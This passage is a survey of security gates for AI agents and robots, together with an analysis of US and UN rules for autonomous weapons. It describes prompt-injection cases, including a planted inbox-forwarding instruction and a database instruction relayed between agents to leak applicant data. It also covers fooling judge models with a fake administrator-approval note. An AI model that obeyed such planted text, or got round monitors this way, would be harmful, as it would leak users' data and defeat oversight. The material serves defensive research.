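In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, and they permit only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The model therefore proposes three new permissions: to read recent emails, to look up the user's Slack details and to post on Slack. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts the Slack posting permission to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.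 No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails and the agent finishes the summary.

The model that proposes new rules also reads untrusted text, so an attacker could get it to propose permission to send email. To prevent this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old rules did not. If they would, the change needs approval. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically. This lets Progent handle the kind of task that CaMeL's designers exclude, but someone has to judge whether the extra requests in the email are legitimate.

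*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user. Unlike Progent, AgentSpec allows any action that no rule mentions, so a forgotten rule lets a dangerous action through instead of blocking a useful one.

In a simulated household, AgentSpec's rules stopped a robot from completing any of the dangerous instructions in the test. Without them, the robot completed 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed only from 59% to 54%. But Wang and colleagues wrote them by hand from descriptions of the hazards in the test. When a language model wrote the rules, they caught only 71% of the risky cases.

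### Security and lost usefulness

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent completed 59.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, repeated the comparison on 15 openly available models, most of them small enough to run on local hardware. They added a design of their own, CapLite, and measured cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes:

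| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 44% | 676 | 63,000 |
| CaMeL | 25% | 20 | 94,000 |
| CapLite | 28% | 0 | 17,000 |

A weak model may be unable to write a working program for CaMeL, in which case it doesn't finish the task. This happened in 68% of runs with one model. With Progent, a weak model may instead write a bad rule that permits an attack. Shi and colleagues had reported that Progent cut successful attacks with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, a factor of 40, even though their simulated user approved every request for more permissions. On Xu and colleagues' models, Progent cut successful attacks by a factor of between three and four.

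CapLite checks actions with fixed code instead of rules written by the model. The model must commit to its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text, and the code permits an action only if the recipient, amount or other critical detail appears in the user's request. This is why no attacks succeeded, although CapLite doesn't restrict what the agent writes in the body of a message. Few tasks were completed, mostly because the small models planned poorly and often left out an action that the task needed. Only 8–12% of the failures came from requests that left a critical detail for the agent to look up.

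Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a separate set of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points on average, but by only 13 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Even without an outside check, the strongest models also resist attacks better. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 36% of attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still need a check, because Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests. Capability alone does not protect a model, since Xu and colleagues found in two families of models that more attacks succeeded against the larger versions.

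### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first agent coordinated the work, the second read the database and the third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

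The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if even one tool returns untrusted data. They propose giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the two channels. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures measure only whether attackers could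 change the agents' actions, not whether they could corrupt the data in an action that the user wanted.

A military headquarters that used one agent to summarise intelligence and another to task drones would face the same danger. If the summary became part of the tasking order, text an enemy had planted in a captured document could reach the second agent as a command.

### What a gate can enforce

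*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's theory of monitors to agents whose actions nobody can undo. If a gate always has correct answers to the factual questions in its rules, it can enforce exactly those prohibitions whose violations it can recognise from the history it keeps. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. A monitor that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce that rule.

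Many useful rules depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains private information. The gate then needs a second model to make that judgement, and this model makes mistakes. For each rate of missed activations, the available information sets a minimum rate of false ones, which no combination of rules can lower without better information.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attacks. When the method had to guarantee a miss rate of 5% or less, it made every judge block every instruction, because that guarantee requires at least 19 attacks and each half of the data had only 17 or 18. When the limit was 10%, one of the better judges still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

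Judges can also be manipulated. Ray told them, in a short note added to the text they read, that an administrator had already approved the action. For eight of the 11 judges, the share of attacks they missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. The gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the gate was on. A developer who records an agent's behaviour without a gate and then calculates which actions the gate would have stopped will miss attacks like these five.

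### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose an agent may transfer up to $1,000 at a time and no more than $5,000 a day to any one recipient. If it tries to send the same person $900 ten times in one day, a check that examines each transfer separately allows all ten, a total of $9,000. A check that keeps a running total refuses the sixth, which would bring the total to $5,400.

A running total for each recipient doesn't limit how much the agent sends overall. If it sends five transfers of $900 to each of two accounts, each account's total stays under the $5,000 limit, but $9,000 leaves the bank. Catching this requires another counter for the total across all recipients. A weapon has the same problem if its rules limit the expected civilian harm from each strike but not the total across strikes.

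To keep history, the gate needs a counter for each recipient and day. It also needs a trustworthy clock, because anyone who can move the clock forward can start a new day with a fresh allowance. Finally, it has to handle requests that arrive together. If the gate checks two $900 transfers against a total of $3,600 before recording either, both will pass and the total will reach $5,400.

Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested their own answer to the last problem, a system that issues a single-use permission for one exact action. In each of 100 tests, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded.

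Rules that depend on history are also harder to check. Ray shows that a program can always work out whether a rule could ever take effect if the counters only go up, as they do for daily caps, although the calculation may be long. If the rules can use two counters that also go down, as an account balance does, no program can answer that question in every case. Rule writers who want software to find their mistakes therefore need a less expressive language.

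Some rules about sequences of tool calls are easier to check before the agent starts. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a cyber-security agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. This rule is awkward to express in CaMeL's policies because they examine one call at a time. CaMeLoT instead takes the whole plan, which CaMeL's privileged model has already written as a program, and converts it into a map of every path the program could take. A model checker then searches the map for a path that leaves a ticket open. If it finds one, the agent gets that path as feedback and rewrites the plan before calling any tools.

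The plan supplies some, but not all, of the information about the future that Schneider's monitors lacked. A plan that ends by closing the ticket still fails if the ticket system is down. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a plan that would have been safe.

### One failed condition is enough

A gate with several conditions can combine them by adding up risk scores and blocking the action when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii found this method in a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scored only 0.38 and went through. With the same weights, even a message certain to be asking for a password would have scored about 0.45 and gone through.

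Zabolotnii proposes that an action should go ahead only if every mandatory condition has been evaluated and met. High confidence in the target, for instance, could not make up for an expired authorisation. Decision theorists call such a rule non-compensatory.

Human review is one of the conditions, and it counts only if a qualified person can answer before the deadline. If nobody can, the system must wait or stop, and must never treat silence as approval. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote workers would have failed this condition for many of the waiting cars.

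Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 invented cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. With the weights and threshold from a published example, the scoring rule allowed 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked. After Zabolotnii tuned the threshold with hindsight, the scoring rule matched the veto rule in every case, because any single warning was now enough to block a change. When each warning sign can occur alone, the two rules agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

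A veto rule cannot stop a danger that none of its conditions covers. When a language model from another company wrote 124 new cases without having seen the rules, the veto rule allowed 35 of the 79 cases it should have stopped.

Each added veto also increases the chance of wrongly blocking an acceptable action. If a gate has ten independent conditions and each wrongly fails 2% of the time, it will block 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of acceptable actions. That may be tolerable for a bank transfer that can wait for a person to review it, but each added condition needs a much stronger justification for an interceptor with seconds to fire.

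Wu and colleagues apply the same principle to evidence. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence never counts as approval, and a permission becomes invalid if anyone changes the action after the check. The researchers, who work for a security company, acknowledge that their check cannot establish that the evidence is true, that the request reflects what the person wanted, or that the agent has no other way to act.

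### SafeGate: checking a robot's orders

When an agent controls a robot, a harmless-sounding command can lead to someone being hurt. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which examines each spoken or written command before the robot starts planning.

A language model first lists the hazards. It considers the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving, and looks each time for physical, psychological, operational and delayed harm. It also lists what it doesn't know. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that people have written, which states how to prevent it. A fixed set of rules then makes the decision:

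- Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
- Defer to a person if critical information is missing, if a severe hazard may not be preventable, or if a hazard matches no template.
- Authorise the command otherwise.

An authorised command comes with a "task safety contract", a list of conditions for the robot's behaviour. Some must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and others make the robot stop at once. Software checks the robot's plan against the contract, and a runtime monitor checks again before and after each action. After halting the robot, the monitor rejects every further action, so the planner cannot bypass the halt.

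Obi and colleagues tested the first part, up to the decision, on 230 commands. These included 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones, and most of the rest were ambiguous:

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone, with a safety prompt | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with a safety prompt | 12% | 0% |
| SELP, an earlier rule-based system | 86% | 26% |
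| RoboGuard, an earlier rule-based system | 75% | 39% |

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most informative, because SafeGate used the same model. Both blocked every unsafe command, but SafeGate's structured questions and fixed rules let it authorise far more of the safe ones. With no errors on 100 unsafe commands, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3/*n* rule.

SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" when nobody has told the robot what is in the bottle. It asked for clarification on only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

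In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. Because all 30 were hazardous, a gate that refused everything would have achieved the same result as SafeGate. The team also ran the full system on a real robot but reported no numbers for that test.

SafeGate's decision rules always give the same answer for the same list of hazards, but a language model writes the list. The gate defers to a person if the model identifies a hazard that has no template, but authorises the command if the model misses the hazard altogether. Arkin's ethical governor had the same weakness, since it could not protect a hospital that was not on the map and that the sensors had not detected.

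### LeanSafeHRC: a monitor with proofs

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people in factories, and does not involve language models. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked mathematical proofs about them. The proofs apply to the code that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches a verified design.

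The monitor takes in the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the force between them, whether a person is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares these readings with preset limits and chooses a response:

| Assessed risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Person at a safe distance | Continue |
| Warning | Person fairly close, or robot too fast | Slow down |
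| Danger | Person very close, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

The main theorems hold for every possible combination of readings and limits. The monitor never selects a response that its policy forbids for the assessed risk. It lets the robot continue at full speed only when it has assessed the risk as safe. It always selects the mildest response the policy allows, so it never stops the robot needlessly by the policy's standard.

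These proofs are short because the program is little more than a set of comparisons and a table. That simplicity is an advantage in a safety monitor and meets Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to verify completely. Testing alone could not give the same assurance, since Rashid ran the monitor on seven example situations and the theorems cover every situation.

However, the theorems do not show that the limits are sensible. Suppose the protective stop begins when a person is 0.25 m away. A robot arm that approaches at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 m before it stops, so it hits the person even though the monitor responded exactly as proved. The monitor assesses each set of readings separately and does not predict where the arm is going, so whoever sets the limits has to allow for the stopping distance.

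The proofs cover only how the monitor chooses a response from the readings it receives. They assume that the sensors are accurate and up to date, and that the robot carries out the response. If a dirty sensor reports that a person is 2 m away when they are 0.2 m away, the monitor will let the robot continue, even though it is working as proved. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to live sensors or a physical robot, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

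## What the US directive and the UN text require

A proof like Rashid's holds for any set of limits, but someone has to choose them. For autonomous weapons, the closest things to a published specification are a Pentagon directive and a text that diplomats have been drafting in Geneva. Both include provisions for monitors, permission checks and safe states, mostly under other names. Neither sets a failure rate, although the 1968 criteria for American nuclear weapons and the treaty on mines both do. Anyone testing a weapon against either text must first decide what counts as a pass.

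The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It is internal policy that binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA's armed drones. The department's rules call for updating or cancelling a directive within ten years, which for this one means by January 2033.

### Paragraph 1.2.a as a test plan

Most of the engineering is in paragraph 1.2.a:

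| The weapon must | What a tester could measure | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Work as expected against adversaries who adapt | What a skilled attacking team can make it do | The team's skill, equipment and time |
| Finish an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits | Time and place of every attack in trials | How many violations are tolerable |
| Otherwise stop, or get more input from an operator | How often and how fast it stops when testers force it past a limit | The deadline |
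| Resist tampering | Time and tools needed to alter a captured weapon | How much resistance is enough |
| Show operators its status | How long a crew takes to notice a planted fault | The deadline |
| Let operators switch functions on and off | Delay between the command and the effect | The deadline |
| Allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | How many planted errors operators catch | What level is appropriate |

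Limits on time and area are the easiest to test. Before each trial, the operator writes down where the weapon may attack and until when, and the tester compares every attack with that record. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 trials without a violation would show that violations occur in fewer than 1% of engagements like those tested. The test needs a written record because the directive ties the limits to what commanders and operators intend, and a tester can't check an attack against an unrecorded intention. The tester also needs an independent measure of position. If spoofing has shifted a drone's apparent position by 300 metres, the drone's own log may record every attack as inside the area even if some were outside it.

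Resistance to adaptive adversaries is much harder to test, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet. If 50 kinds of jamming fail and the 51st works, the enemy will use the 51st every time. A tester can report only what a particular team achieved with particular equipment in a given number of weeks. A buyer could still write such a test into a contract. The directive calls for resistance to "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so the weapon need not resist attacks that no real enemy could mount.

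The requirement to show operators the system's status addresses a fault that contributed to the *Gettysburg* shootdown, in which sailors on watch didn't know that their equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had stopped working. A tester could disable that equipment without warning during an exercise and time how long the crew takes to notice.

Testers cannot measure whether a level of human judgement is "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the directive explains the word or specifies who decides. But testers can plant false alarms among real ones and count how many of the false ones operators reject. That would supply the figures on operator vetoes missing from Patriot's public record.

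The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This amounts to a requirement for a runtime monitor. But the directive does not require the monitor to be independent of the software it watches, so a company could argue that a targeting network that checks its own confidence is enough. The ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft is stricter because it requires separate, assured components around the untrusted software.

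### When the link fails

The directive contains no specific rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. "Communications degradation" appears only in a list of possible causes of failure, alongside jamming, spoofing and decoys. Designers have to work out the rule from other paragraphs:

- A weapon that can't stay within its limits must stop or ask the operator. With the link down it can't ask, so it has to stop.
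- An autonomous weapon that is still within its limits may carry on, because it didn't need the operator to choose its targets in the first place.
- A semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, can't simply start choosing its own when the link fails. A weapon with an autonomous mode has to go through the rules for autonomous weapons.

This leaves a gap when the drone loses its link on the final approach to a truck, just before a bus pulls up beside the truck. If the drone is inside its area and its time limit hasn't expired, the paragraph on limits doesn't require it to abort unless someone had already set a limit on nearby civilians. A tester can find out what the drone does by cutting the link at random moments during practice attacks, but the directive doesn't specify which behaviour should pass.

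### What is exempt

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, systems that aren't weapons, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as by wire or laser. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact appears to belong in the last group. The exemption for mines is odd from an engineering point of view, because a mine with a sensor attacks whatever sets it off without a person's approval. Mines are, however, subject to the thresholds in their own treaty.

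Other exemptions cover only the senior review, in which three high-ranking officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Four kinds of system can skip this review, though they must still meet paragraph 1.2.a:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against time-critical or saturation attacks
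- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

Patriot and the ship-based Aegis system would normally qualify for the two defensive exemptions because they defend bases and ships. These weapons have the best-documented record of shooting at friendly aircraft, and the exemptions don't rule out that mistake. The exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people, but a crewed aircraft such as a two-seat Tornado counts as materiel. They are still reasonable for defence against missiles that give a crew a minute or less to respond, since a ban on automatic defence would also lead to deaths. However, they leave the safety case for these systems dependent on ordinary testing.

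The 2023 version widened this exemption, according to Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). Scharre writes that people no longer have to be at the same site as the weapon, where they could physically shut it down. The military could put a supervised Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. For the defence of uncrewed vehicles, the wording doesn't require the attack to be time-critical.

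The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and Scharre reads the directive as now letting any one of the reviewing officials ask for the waiver. It is hard to judge how much the review restrains anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it, and in January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming any weapon.

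### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 version of the directive required testing and other measures to "ensure" that autonomous weapons worked as intended. The 2023 version requires these measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Human Rights Watch found the new phrase six times in the 2023 text and nowhere in the 2012 text. It regards the new wording as weaker, and Scharre also calls it a softer requirement.

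"Confidence" is softer than "ensure", which set a standard no test could prove was met, but it has a definite meaning in statistics. A tester can work with it once the tolerable failure rate and the level of confidence are fixed. To be 95% confident that fewer than one engagement in 1,000 goes wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The word "sufficient" specifies neither the failure rate nor the confidence level. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so its drafters evidently expected somebody to set them. Publishing the thresholds would address much of the criticism, whichever verb the directive used.

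A new passage in the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not as "never engaging targets". Every monitor faces this trade-off between false and missed activations, and it is better to state it openly. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be exactly right for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control. The directive does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon outright.

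Another change in wording affects what a tester would count as a failure. The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators hadn't meant to target, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that harm from damaged civilian infrastructure would no longer count. The definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which covers much of that harm but requires a judgement rather than a simple count. If a drone hits the right truck and bursts the water main underneath, the tester has to decide whether the damage was acceptable before scoring the trial.

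The Pentagon also deleted a phrase about loss of control to unauthorised parties. Human Rights Watch connects the deletion with repeated US objections to the word "control" in multilateral talks, while an official told campaigners that it was for technical accuracy. The directive still includes the engineering requirement that weapons be protected against interference by unauthorised parties.

The argument for the 2023 text is that it added requirements. The old version required only a time limit. The new one also requires a geographic limit, so in Scharre's reading the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and area. Human Rights Watch also welcomes this change. Before development, reviewers must now verify that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings,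 targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, though officials decide what "substantially" means.

### Testing after changes

The directive's testing section is more specific than its policy section. Testers have to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, attack the software repeatedly to check its cybersecurity, and confirm after every later change that "critical safety features have not been degraded".

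Testers must also identify any new operating states, and they may have to retest the whole system if its state transition matrix changes. The matrix sets out which states the system can move between. Suppose a drone's software moves it from "attack" to "return" when the link fails, and an update makes it stay in "attack" instead. The update may alter one line of code and leave target recognition untouched, but it changes the matrix, so it could trigger a full retest. Few provisions in either text bear so directly on fail-safe behaviour, but the directive leaves the decision to require a full retest to the Pentagon's director of operational testing.

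Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, the reviewers must also verify that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Patriot's failure at Dhahran shows why speed matters, because the corrected software arrived a day too late. A tester could measure this speed by planting a fault in a weapon at a remote base and timing how long it takes to get corrected software running there.

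### The UN draft of December 2025

The Geneva text belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, the same treaty framework that contains the Protocol on mines. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, "without prejudging its nature", which means without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The version dated 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists five measures in section III.7 that states should take to provide it:

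| Measure | Could a tester measure it? |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | Records can show that a person did so, but not how well |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Yes for duration, area and number; target types depend on recognition |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself | Yes, once somebody defines "significant" |
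| Timely deactivation, and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Yes, but the draft sets no deadline or failure rate |
| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | Yes for the perimeter; the rest depends on recognition |

The cap on the number of engagements is the most useful of these limits when target recognition fails, but the Pentagon's directive has no explicit counterpart. Suppose a drone picks the wrong target in 2% of its attacks. With a cap of five attacks, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With a cap of 50, it is about 64%. A counter inside the weapon can enforce the cap without having to recognise targets. However, a separate cap for each drone doesn't limit the total. Twenty drones capped at five attacks each could make 100 attacks, of which two would be wrong on average.

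The rule on mission parameters is also well suited to a fixed check. The drone's boundary, time limit and target list can be stored in memory that its software can't write to, and a tester can compare the contents before and after a flight. The draft specifically mentions changes through real-time machine learning. A network that keeps learning in flight could start to classify tractors as tanks, even though the entry on the target list is still "tanks". Comparing the list alone wouldn't reveal this change, so the tester would also have to compare the network's stored weights.

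The words "and/or" weaken the measure on deactivation. A drone with no antenna, like the ones that apparently struck Zaporizhzhia, could satisfy it with a self-destruct timer, even though nobody could call off the attack. Self-destruct mechanisms can also perform much worse in war than on a test range, as the M85 bomblet's did. The Protocol on mines therefore sets percentages for how reliable such devices must be. The draft on autonomous weapons adopts these devices but sets no percentages for them.

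The list as a whole sets out what states "should" do. The draft words a few prohibitions more strongly, including a ban on using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. A tester could contribute evidence about whether a weapon's effects can be anticipated and limited, but how well anyone must be able to anticipate them is a legal question.

### What changed by September 2026

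According to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the July draft had dropped the restriction of these weapons to military objects before the final session began. The ICRC asks for the restriction back. It wanted to limit the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes.

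Engineers, as well as lawyers, have a reason to want this restriction. A recognition system can learn to identify tanks, and a tester can measure how often it is right. But whether a bus is a lawful target depends on who is using it at that moment, which may not show in any image. Dropping the restriction removed the version of the target rule that a machine had the best chance of following. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the draft did not include one.

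The paragraph on human judgement and control, now number 36, still contained most of the other measures when delegates met on 31 August. In a statement the next day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged them to keep the limits on scale, targets, time, space and number of engagements, the rule that only a human may change mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. It also asked them to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

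UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, and the group adopted its report by consensus the following day. At a preparatory meeting the week after, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions of "important paragraphs" and last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The delegate didn't name the paragraphs. At the same meeting, In den Bosch said the report still contained a requirement for control and human judgement, with measures for exercising it.

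A United Nations transcript of the group's last day shows that Türkiye intended to read that requirement loosely. Türkiye said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, and that the text does not require constant direct human control. The first reading is compatible with a fixed check on the parameters. Türkiye also spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only "judgment". Read literally, that would let an automatic monitor supply the control.

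The definition also changed. The December draft covered a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, while paragraph 25 of the adopted report requires only that the parts work together. The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without an operator stepping in. In den Bosch recorded the understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. An interceptor sold as a defence against drones would presumably count if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

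The chair also explained that a system falls outside the definition if people have chosen a particular formation as the target, but not if they have named a category and left the system to find members of it. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction. Its directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a target group that an operator can select, but a model of tank as too general.

Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording leaves unclear where the system begins and ends. In a network, one sensor may find the target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. This is a serious practical problem for testers, because ten sensors, three analysis programs and five weapons make 150 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 45,000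 trials. A permission check at each of the five weapons would be far less work to verify, but it would still depend on the network's target data.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Many governments supported turning the text into a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 accepted it as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 in a joint statement a year earlier. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the adopted report understated the group's progress but was sufficient to begin negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference launch negotiations on binding rules.

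The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without doing so. Jurist reports that it gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be legally binding. The CCW has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the laws of war already cover these weapons. At the September meeting, its delegate had accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. The delegate had also argued that autonomous weapons could bring large benefits under those laws. Supporters of a treaty answered that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98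 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favorably. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Diplomats are very slow."

Russia's position would make a common test almost impossible, because a weapon could pass under one country's idea of control and fail under another's. The content of the rules matters more to a tester than their legal form, since voluntary norms of the American kind could include numerical limits and a treaty could easily omit them. The expert group could use its two years to add a deadline for deactivation and a maximum failure rate for self-destruction. The CCW's members have agreed on such figures before,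 in the Protocol on mines.
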